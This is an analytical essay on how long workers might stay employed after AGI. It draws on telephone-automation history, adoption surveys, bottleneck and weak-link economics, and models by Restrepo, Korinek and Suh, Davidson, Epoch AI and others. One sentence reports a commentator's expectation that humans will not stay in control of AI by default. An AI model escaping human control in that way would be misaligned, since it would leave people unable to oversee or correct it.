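Sarma and colleagues use the term "diffusion crux" for the disagreement over how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. People who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Offices can get AI over their existing networks, without new cables or telephones. Unlike a dynamo or a switchboard, a sufficiently capable AI might also learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own installation.

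AT&T's list of obstacles gives a rough idea of how much time an AI could save by helping to install itself. A very capable AI could have proposed the new numbering system in an afternoon, and also rewritten the billing procedures and compiled the directories. But it could not have installed the handsets, approved the new prices or made customers willing to dial their own calls. An accounting firm has far less equipment to replace than a telephone company, so the AI would probably save it a larger share of the time. The firm's clients and professional regulator would still have to accept the result.

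New firms could avoid much of this by designing their work around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with electric motors. Most of AT&T's customers could not switch to a rival, whereas a company can change its translation agency in a week. This suggests a shorter lag in competitive industries with few licences and short contracts. Monopoly alone does not explain AT&T's slowness, though, since Feigenbaum and Gross argue that its size and the way regulators set its prices gave it good reasons to invest in machines.

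People who expect slow diffusion reply that user numbers are the wrong comparison, because the economic effects come from deep integration. They also expect political resistance from workers and the public. In a 2026 New York Times column, reprinted by the Oman Observer as *How fast can AI change the workplace?*, Ross Douthat suspects that AI insiders underestimate how far contracts, union rules, staff morale and outside politics restrain employers. A company that knew AI was cheaper might still avoid mass layoffs and shrink its workforce through slower hiring and attrition.

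If employers cut jobs only by not replacing people who leave, the length of the delay depends on how often people leave. According to AT&T's internal memos, up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, an employer that stopped hiring would lose 64% of its operators in two years without dismissing anyone. At 10% a year, it would take five years to lose 41%. Employees would probably leave less often if other firms had also stopped hiring, so the real decline might be slower.

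Experiments with AI at work help explain why even the trial stage can be slow. Sarma and colleagues cite one at Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. A firm has to learn which tasks the model can do well, and may have to learn this again with each new model. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but such misjudgement is still a problem for any manager who judges a trial by employees' impressions.

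Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence accumulating gradually will settle the central disagreement. Weak productivity figures could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that firms are still making investments that will pay off later, as factory owners were in 1910. Evidence about today's tools may also tell us little about an AI that can install itself. A prediction that AI will spread rapidly after AGI is therefore hard to refute, because it could still be true after many years of slow adoption before AGI. Anyone who relies on it should be able to say which obstacles the AI would remove and how.

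### What adoption figures count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. Figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because the new wording would itself produce a jump. When the question stayed the same, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

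Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A year earlier the figure was 27%. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings, no more than a year earlier. This could be because firms are still reorganising, or because the agents are not very useful.

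Neither survey measures displacement. The Census figure gives a bakery with four employees the same weight as a bank with 40,000, and it counts a firm as a user whether AI drafts one email a week or handles every customer complaint. A firm that adopts AI can grow and hire more people. A firm can also lose staff without adopting AI, as when a translation agency's clients start using it themselves. Low adoption makes it unlikely that firms have already replaced many of their own employees with AI, but high adoption would not show that they had.

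The telephone figures were much better in this respect, since each exchange that switched to dial needed far fewer operators. But the number of operators in the telephone industry rose nationally, from roughly 140,000 in the 1920 census to nearly 190,000 in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones were on dial. The network had grown faster than the machines had replaced people. The national total therefore hid the job losses, which had begun in Norfolk eleven years earlier.

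## How long people stay necessary once AI does most of the work

A firm that uses AI for most of a job may still need people for the rest. A bottleneck task is one that production requires and AI cannot yet do, so it limits the gain from automating everything else. Employers need people for that task until AI can do it, and sometimes they need more people than before. The grace period can therefore outlast the diffusion lag by however long AI takes to learn the last few tasks.

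### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a lawyer's work on a contract consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI learns to do nine of them at negligible cost. The lawyer now spends all her time on the tenth, negotiating with the other side, and finishes ten contracts in the time one used to take. If competition lowers the price in proportion, a contract costs a tenth as much as before.

The number of lawyers then depends on how many more contracts clients want when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies sales by 10^*e*. Each lawyer handles ten times as many contracts, so employment becomes 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e*−1), times its old level. The same reasoning applies at earlier stages. When AI does five of the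 tasks, for example, each lawyer handles twice as many contracts and the price halves.

| Tasks AI does | Lawyers employed if *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 8 | 45 | 100 | 224 |
| 9 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column matches Amodei's suggestion that the last 10% of a job may expand to fill the whole of it. Employment stays flat while AI learns the first nine tasks, then drops to zero when it learns the tenth. In the right-hand column, employment grows to more than three times its starting level just before it drops to zero. Employment falls early enough to serve as a warning only when demand responds weakly to price.

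Real occupations would differ from this example in several ways. If the law firm kept its old price, sales would not grow, and nine in ten of its lawyers would be redundant long before AI could negotiate. Demand may also stop growing, since a client who buys ten times as many contracts might have no use for a hundred times as many. And jobs would disappear more gradually if AI could negotiate simple contracts years before difficult ones.

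### An economy in which AI can do everything

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, modelled the same process for a whole economy. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. AI needs α(ω) units of compute to do one unit of work of type ω. If people supply *L* units of that work and the economy devotes *Q* units of compute to it, the total amount done is *L* + *Q*/α(ω).

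Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. Possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. It may include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. His sense of "bottleneck" is broader than the one used above, because it covers essential work that AI can already do.

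In the long run, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the number of people would limit how much of it got done while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. It would then be worth assigning some compute to that work. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may do some supplementary work without it.

Wages converge to the value of the compute that a worker saves. If an engineer's most demanding task would require compute that could earn $40 an hour elsewhere (an invented figure), her wage settles at $40 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Workers doing supplementary work that is left entirely to people earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise someone would replace them.

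Output keeps growing with compute but wages do not, so the labour share falls to zero. Total wages still end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce as they did before, so the market must pay workers as a whole at least that much. The argument can fail if the group would have to compete with AI for land or energy, and even where it holds, particular workers can lose a great deal.

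How people lose work to AI depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, people may keep a task that AI can already do, because the economy has better uses for its computers. Once compute is cheap enough, they move gradually to other work, and wages don't drop suddenly. If compute is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and employment in that task drops at once. When AI can do every task that a group of workers can do, their pay falls abruptly to the cost of the compute that replaces them, because they lose the premium they had earned for scarce skills.

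In Restrepo's model, the grace period lasts as long as it takes to build enough data centres if compute is scarce. If compute is plentiful, there is no grace period, because the model leaves out the trials, reorganisation and approvals that delay adoption in real firms. Restrepo does not put dates on either path or say which is more likely. Everyone in the model also finds work at some wage, so it cannot show how long displaced people would go without a job.

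### Weak links

Restrepo's result that the labour share falls to zero depends heavily on the assumption that AI can eventually do everything. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate economies with and without that assumption. The labour share falls to zero if machines take over every task, but it eventually rises to 100% if people keep 3% of tasks forever, because machines make everything else so abundant that only the human tasks are scarce. In an intermediate case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the labour share stays at a little under two-thirds.

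Jones and Tonetti call essential tasks "weak links", since the scarcest ones limit total output. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks produces only finite output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

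(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. They also apply the formula to all the cognitive work a remote worker could do, which they put at a third of GDP. If that work became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, rise by half at σ = 0.5, and more than triple at σ = 0.75. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything displaced office workers would produce in new jobs.

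In this example, AI has taken over all remote cognitive work, yet GDP has risen by less than a fifth. Weak links can therefore hold back growth without holding back displacement, so slow growth would be poor evidence that office jobs were safe.

Jones and Tonetti offer historical support. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with their existing machines still improving. On this estimate, most of the gains came from extending machines to new tasks. But the estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses automated and when, an approach Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

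If automation continues at its historical pace, their simulated growth rate reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also expects the large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in what the blogger describes as the economists' fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner. The theory alone cannot settle this, since it describes what happens after the last weak link is automated but not when AI will be able to automate it.

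### Bottlenecks in software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers use AI heavily and leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that complete a task on their own.

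Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and people often try new tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had submitted code on the corresponding date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They measured how each person's weekly output changed from its average over the eleven weeks before adoption. As a check, they made the same comparison for two tools without AI and found very small effects.

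Developers who had adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, which are recorded sets of code changes, rose by 180%. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. The number of new apps broadly increased in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, if code accounted for half of what goes into the next stage, an infinite supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

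The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits because it covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting a tool. For the newer tools, that is roughly a tenth as many developers as the commit figure covers. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, and the developers in the study adopted their tools no later than December 2025.

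The length of the grace period depends largely on how long review and release continue to need people. Both are computer-based work that AI could learn, and agents already help with some review. The gain in releases grew from about 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three generations of tools, so the bottleneck has not completely blocked further gains. Demirer and colleagues measured output, not employment, so their results don't show whether firms will respond to faster coding by hiring more reviewers or fewer programmers.

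### Ten to twenty years of joint work

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects people and AI to keep working together for 10 to 20 years. He thinks AI will improve unevenly and enter the economy gradually, much as new workers have through immigration and trade. He argues that a person has something to contribute as long as the person and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. He also doubts that work will run out, because people develop new tastes and find new problems as they solve old ones.

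Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks 10 to 20 years is plausible if people stay in control of AI, which he does not expect by default. But he thinks unemployment would rise steadily through the second half of that period. Workers would repeatedly have to move into jobs that were not previously worth paying for, and AI would take over many of those before people settled into them. New tasks would help only if people could do them better than AI, or at least well enough to be worth including. Working with people would also slow AI down, so a firm might drop them sooner than Krier expects.

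Unemployment can rise even if everyone who loses a job eventually finds another. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles at 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%. If AI doubles job losses to 2% a month, and the need to retrain lowers the share who find work each month to 15%, unemployment settles at 2/(2 + 15), or about 12%, which is above the 10% that Anthropic compares to a bad recession.

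If Krier's period of joint work began in 2026, it would end between 2036 and 2046, while the rise in unemployment that Mowshowitz expects would begin between 2031 and 2036. They can therefore agree about how long people stay useful and still differ by 5 to 10 years on when the grace period ends. Both estimates are personal judgements, not based on a model or data. Krier's also assumes that ordinary workers have something to add to AI. The LessWrong post *Why I'm worried about job loss* expresses doubt that most workers have the unwritten, strategic knowledge that would make an AI more useful.

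### Comparative advantage

People might also keep well-paid work after AI surpasses them at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), using comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least. In an example from his 2026 repost, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

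This works only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people, and Smith proposes compute. Suppose a better program could handle the appointment with a hundredth of the compute. Using that compute for the appointment would mean giving up only $20 of engineering work, so the AI would take over. Since the doctor's hour is worth a fifth of the AI's, she could compete only by charging about $4.

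Smith replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and raises the value of the compute's other uses. On that view, wages could rise indefinitely. Restrepo's model partly supports his argument, because people continue to earn the value of the compute their work saves. But when compute is the scarce input in that model, the value of each additional unit falls until it reaches a floor, and wages eventually stop growing.

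Even if Smith is right about specialisation, specialisation does not determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people to horses, which we still keep for leisure but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Smith takes the comparison seriously. He warns that if data centres can turn ever more energy into compute, their owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food or fuel, so he favours limits on the energy and land that AI uses. He also cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall sharply when machines take over the last task, and comparative advantage then supports them only at that lower level. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that comparative advantage rests on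 simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable.

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long compute could stay scarce. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second, based on an estimate for 2023, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If a brain performs 10^16, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. His numbers imply that computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that rate, computers would match the combined capacity of human brains in about 2049, or in about 2060 if a brain performs 10^18.

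However, AI does not have to imitate a brain. If it needed only a hundredth of a brain's compute to do the same work, computers would catch up about 11 years earlier, and building data centres faster would bring the date forward further. Scarce compute could protect some workers for decades and others hardly at all, depending on how efficiently AI does their work.

### Work that has to wait for robots

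AI that can do any office job still needs a suitable machine to install a boiler. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will likely still do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

A robot has to be cheap as well as capable to replace a worker. A robot that costs $100,000, works 4,000 hours a year for five years and needs $5 of power and maintenance per hour would cost $10 an hour in total. That is less than a cleaner costs in a rich country but more than one who earns $3 an hour in a poor country, so the grace period for cleaners could end many years earlier in the rich country. For jobs that vary a lot and employ few people, such as restoring old violins, it may never be worth designing a machine.

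Factories also need time to produce enough robots. If manufacturers made a million in the first year and doubled production annually, they would have built 100 million after about seven years, or after about thirteen if production grew by 30% a year. AI could help design the robots and factories, but someone would still have to obtain the materials, build the plants and test the machines around people.

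A lag in robotics would let accountants and other displaced office workers move into physical jobs, provided that they can do the work and that employers want more of it done. If millions of them applied for the same jobs, pay in those jobs could fall long before the robots arrived. The lag would therefore delay mass unemployment more than it would delay a fall in pay.

### Services that customers want from a person

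Some customers will pay for a human waiter or musician even if a machine does the job better. Unlike the other sources of delay, this preference might never disappear. Jones and Tonetti give professional sport as an example, and Restrepo thinks hospitality and live performance could remain human work.

Restrepo is less sure about therapy and medicine. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its client perfectly and is available at any hour, and he asks whether people would still insist on a human. Many might change their minds once the AI was good and cheap. Human therapists could then survive as a luxury, with little work for any but the most sought-after.

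People can also consume only so much personal attention. In one-to-one services, each hour of work takes up an hour of a customer's time. If all adults worked 30 hours a week in such jobs, the adults, children and elderly people they served would have to receive the same total number of hours. Care of the very young and very old could absorb much of that time, but few healthy adults want a coach or companion beside them for most of the working week. A teacher with twenty pupils takes up twenty hours of other people's time for each hour of paid work. Handmade goods avoid this limit because the buyer doesn't have to be present while they are made, but buyers must still be willing to pay more for them than for machine-made versions.

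## Models and forecasts that put a number of years on displacement

Slow adoption, bottleneck tasks and a preference for human service can all delay displacement. Economists and forecasters who estimate the delay in years have to make assumptions about how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how many workers it then displaces.

### How steep the adoption curve is

Technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms come round. Economists often describe this pattern with a logistic curve,

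*a*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *a* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year *t*, *m* is the midpoint, when half of them have, and *k* sets the steepness. Rearranging gives ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) = *k*(*t* − *m*). The left-hand side is about −2.2 when *a* is 10% and +2.2 when *a* is 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/*k* years. Adoption rises fastest at the midpoint, by *k*/4 a year.

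Suppose that full adoption of AI would eliminate 15% of workers' jobs, a figure chosen for illustration, and that each of those jobs disappears as soon as the employer adopts AI. The table compares a rise from 10% to 90% adoption over 20 years with the same rise over 5 years, in a workforce of 170 million, about the size of the American one.

| | 20-year spread | 5-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness *k* | 0.22 | 0.88 |
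| Peak displacement, share of the workforce | 0.8% a year | 3.3% a year |
| Peak displacement, people | 1.4 million a year | 5.6 million a year |
| Time from 1% adoption until 5% of workers are displaced | 18 years | 4.4 years |

American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1% of their workers every month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about 12% a year. At its peak, the 20-year spread would raise that yearly rate by about a fifteenth, and the 5-year spread would raise it by a little over a quarter. These increases are more serious than their size suggests, because employers normally hire about as many people as they lose, often for the same kind of work, whereas the jobs in the example disappear for good. The 5-year spread's peak net loss of 3.3% a year is close to the pace at which American employment fell in the recession that began in December 2007.

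The effect on unemployment also depends on how long displaced people take to find other work. The number of extra unemployed people is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the average number of years they spend out of work. At the peak of the 5-year spread, unemployment would be about 1.1 percentage points higher if finding work took four months on average and 3.3 points higher if it took a year. For the 20-year spread, the figures are 0.3 and 0.8 points.

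Early data could help distinguish the 20-year adoption curve from the 5-year one. While adoption is still low, it doubles about every 3 years on the 20-year curve and about every 9 months on the 5-year curve. But those data would not show whether full adoption displaces 2%, 15% or 50% of workers. Each curve also has a fixed steepness, so it does not account for a much better AI released halfway through, which could speed up the remaining adoption.

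### Pay when machines can do ever more complex tasks

The logistic calculation takes the eventual amount of displacement as given. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead models how wages change as machines become able to do a larger share of tasks.

They imagine ranking every small task in the economy by complexity, preferably measured by the compute a machine needs to do it. Adding up a column of numbers takes little compute, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. An automation frontier moves up this ranking at an exponential rate. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier. As with Jones and Tonetti's weak links, output requires every task.

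When machines become able to do a task, this affects pay in two opposite ways. Machines do more of that task, so output rises and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But the people who used to do it must move into those remaining tasks, which lowers what each worker there can earn. The second effect eventually outweighs the first. If the economy has *K* units of machinery and *L* workers, and one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker, then labour stops being scarce once machines can do a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks. From then on, a worker earns no more than a unit of machinery.

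In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of machinery per worker, so labour stops being scarce when machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks, or 91%. Pay rises steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, starts to fall at around 83%, and has lost about 85% of its value by 91%. At that point only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks, but there are more workers than those tasks need.

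Building more machines raises the 91% threshold, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | What the frontier does | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Passes about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, forever | Grows with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Passes every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
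| Aggressive AGI | Passes every task within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Passes many tasks quickly, then meets a long tail of hard ones | Collapses, then starts growing again around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the complexity of human tasks has a limit, and the automation frontier eventually passes it. Wages then collapse however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply that wages end about 64% below their starting level. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, total wages never end up lower than before AGI.

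Korinek and Suh mention an initial rise in pay only for the 20-year scenario, and their starting values may explain this. If nobody built more machines, further automation would reduce pay from the first day. To prevent this, the stock of machines must initially grow by about 2% a year if full automation takes 20 years, and by about 7.5% if it takes 5. Investors can manage the slower pace much more easily. Even with no new machines, pay in the 20-year scenario would take about 11 years to reach its floor, so for several years workers would see little sign of the collapse in their pay.

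If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, some always remain beyond the reach of automation, and pay can rise forever. Whether it does depends on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. At the simulation's parameter values, pay grows in the long run as long as that share shrinks by less than 18% a year, so that it takes about four years or more to halve. Pay grows fastest when the share shrinks by 9% a year, because automation then makes the economy richer about as fast as investment can keep up. In the abstract of one version of the paper, Korinek and Suh say that pay can rise forever if the supply of very complex tasks is large enough. In the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they say that automation has to be slow enough. These amount to the same condition, since the share shrinks more slowly if automation advances slowly or if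 many hard tasks lie ahead of it.

In the "bout of automation" scenario, cognitive work might be automated within a few years while legal or cultural barriers protect other work. Pay would still collapse for several years because investment could not keep up with the automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, likewise concludes that pay may fall if automation is too quick, even if it is never complete.

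Even slow automation can eventually reduce pay. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output. Pay in the business-as-usual scenario then peaks after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, because the fixed resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating. But a society that reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep pay rising even after machines were able to do everything.

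The 5 and 20 years are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The assumed date of full automation therefore determines most of the interval, and the model calculates when pay falls before then. In the aggressive scenario, pay falls about two years before full automation, so a grace period counted from the arrival of AGI would be negative.

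The date also refers to feasibility, although the model treats feasibility and use as almost the same thing. Its firms use machines as soon as it is profitable, without delays from trials, contracts or regulators, so the collapse would probably come later in a real economy. Everyone in the model stays employed, so displacement takes the form of lower pay. Once machines can do everything, output in both AGI scenarios grows by 18% a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained for long. The simulation is better evidence that pay can rise and then fall abruptly than that this will happen in any particular year.

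### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In his 2023 takeoff model, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. His central estimate was about three years.

The model built on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that matched people and arrived at a median date of 2050. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Davidson kept her method of estimating the requirement but added a feedback loop:

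1. AI becomes able to do some of the tasks involved in improving chips and AI software.
2. Research on both speeds up, since AI now does part of it.
3. Better software gets more out of each chip. Davidson therefore counted "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
4. More effective compute produces AI that can do a larger share of the research, and the loop repeats.

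The length of takeoff depends mainly on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do a fifth of them, and on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much. Takeoff then lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold each year, a little over eight years if it grows threefold, and two years if AI speeds up research enough to raise growth to a hundredfold a year. The actual multiple has not been measured because no AI can yet do all cognitive tasks.

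Davidson's three-year estimate covers what AI could do, and firms might be slower to use it, so the grace period could be much longer. But it could be very short for the last tasks, because employers that had spent those three years reorganising around AI for the first fifth of tasks would be ready to hand over the rest.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, later built this idea into a model of the whole economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps the gap in effective compute as one of its central assumptions. If full automation requires *T* units of effective compute and AI has *C*, the share of tasks AI can do is

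*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀)(1 − log₁₀(*T*/*C*)/Δ).

Here *f*₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between when automation picks up and when it is complete. For example, if *f*₀ is 10%, Δ is 4 and AI has a hundredth of the compute it needs for full automation, it can do 55% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. *T* therefore largely determines when full automation arrives, and Δ how gradual the approach is.

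Davidson's headline figure concerns only capability, but *GATE* also tracks whether there is enough compute to run the AI. It calculates the number of "digital workers" doing a task by dividing the compute assigned to the task by the amount needed to match one person. An AI able to do a radiologist's work would have little effect in the first year if there were only enough chips for a thousand copies. The economy then invests part of its extra output in more chips and research, which produces more digital workers. Building chips and factories quickly costs more than building them slowly, so the use of AI lags somewhat behind its capability.

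That still falls well short of a full diffusion lag. In Epoch AI's model, a single imaginary planner decides how to use all the compute in the economy and automates a task whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The planner doesn't have to persuade a hospital board or wait for a contract to expire, and the model leaves out rules that would reserve work for lawyers or judges.

Another reason the model cannot date displacement is that it contains no wages and only two extreme kinds of labour market. By default, displaced workers move at once to tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and never works again after AI takes it over. The true number of people out of work would lie somewhere between none of the displaced and all of them, a range too wide for a government to use in planning unemployment insurance.

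Epoch AI warns against relying on the model's numbers. With the default settings, the economy immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic in *Announcing GATE*. Spending this much buys compute sooner, so automation probably arrives too early in the default run. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, and it leaves out the possibility that developers run short of training data.

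Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* tests how much three additional obstacles matter: uncertain investors, research whose benefits partly go to others, and workers who cannot change tasks. With these obstacles, the world economy in the model still grows by 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks. None of the obstacles represents slow firms, so the result may not hold if firms are slow. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as remaining work.

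### Two calculated lags

Two preprints from 2026 try to calculate the delay between feasibility and use more directly. Song adds an equation for adoption to the model of feasibility and cost already described:

dα/d*t* = λ(*q* − α)*G*.

In this equation, *q* is the share of tasks AI could do and α is the share firms have handed over to it. The gate *G* rises gradually from 0 to 1 as AI becomes cheaper than workers, and it is 0.5 when the two cost the same. When *G* is 1, firms close the gap between α and *q* at a rate of λ, which Song sets at 0.28.

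In Song's worked example, AI becomes able to do 99% of tasks at time 39.69 and firms have handed over 99% of them by time 48.96, a lag of 9.27. Song does not state a unit of time, so the lag can't be assumed to be in years. He also chose every parameter for illustration and took none from data on real firms. The parameters include how fast AI improves, how fast its cost falls and how quickly firms respond.

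The lag is sensitive to those choices. Doubling λ to 0.56 with everything else unchanged cuts the lag to about 3. It also depends on the share of tasks considered. With Song's original parameters, AI can do half of all tasks by time 16, but firms hand over half only at about time 34. The lag is then 18, twice the one he reports, because AI at time 16 still costs about three times as much as a worker. The equation is useful for separating the effect of cost from that of slow firms, but the 9.27 cannot be used to estimate how long either would last.

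Gupta and Kumar (2026) report, as the central empirical finding of *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, that Seattle, Austin and Boston lag the San Francisco Bay Area by two to three years. They score each of 236 occupations from 0 to 1. For every task in an occupation, they multiply its importance by how well AI can do it, how far AI can complete it without handing over to a person, and how widely firms in the region have adopted AI agents. The sum of these products is the occupation's score, and a score that reaches 0.35 counts as moderate risk.

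By this measure, 92% of financial occupations in the Bay Area are at moderate risk in 2027. In Seattle, Austin and Boston, none are at that level of risk in 2027, but 88% are by 2030. The gap of two to three years comes from this difference. However, an accountant's tasks get the same scores for importance and AI ability in every city. Only the adoption curve differs, and Gupta and Kumar chose its parameters for each group of regions.

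| Region | Steepness *k* | Midpoint | Highest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | Early 2024 | 92% |
| Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.62 | Start of 2025 | 85% |
| New York | 0.48 | Late 2025 | 78% |

Patents, venture capital and local employers were used to decide which regions were ahead, but the curves were not estimated from adoption in each city. The lag between cities also varies with the level of adoption. The Bay Area reaches 50% about one year before Seattle, but it reaches 84% about five years before, at the start of 2027 compared with about 2032. Comparing the scores for 2027 with those for 2030 gives a gap of two to three years.

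The steepness, *k*, is the weakest part of the calculation. A *k* of 0.85 means that adoption in the Bay Area goes from 10% to 90% of its highest level in about 5 years. Gupta and Kumar also fitted a curve to McKinsey's surveys of AI use in companies and got a *k* of 0.25, which implies about 18 years. Job advertisements that mention AI gave 0.13, or about 34 years, while a projection by the research firm Gartner implied 2.1, or about 2 years. Gupta and Kumar reasonably object that the McKinsey surveys cover older kinds of AI and that job advertisements measure demand for AI specialists, but neither objection shows that 0.85 is right.

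They also test a lower value. With a *k* of 0.40 in the Bay Area, only 2.5% of all 236 occupations there reach moderate risk by 2027, instead of 71%. This is still well above the 0.13 derived from job advertisements, although they say the test brackets both that value and the calibrated one. They conclude that the order of the regions is robust because San Francisco stays ahead at every speed. But every version of the test gives San Francisco the steepest curve, the earliest midpoint and the highest ceiling, so it was almost bound to stay ahead.

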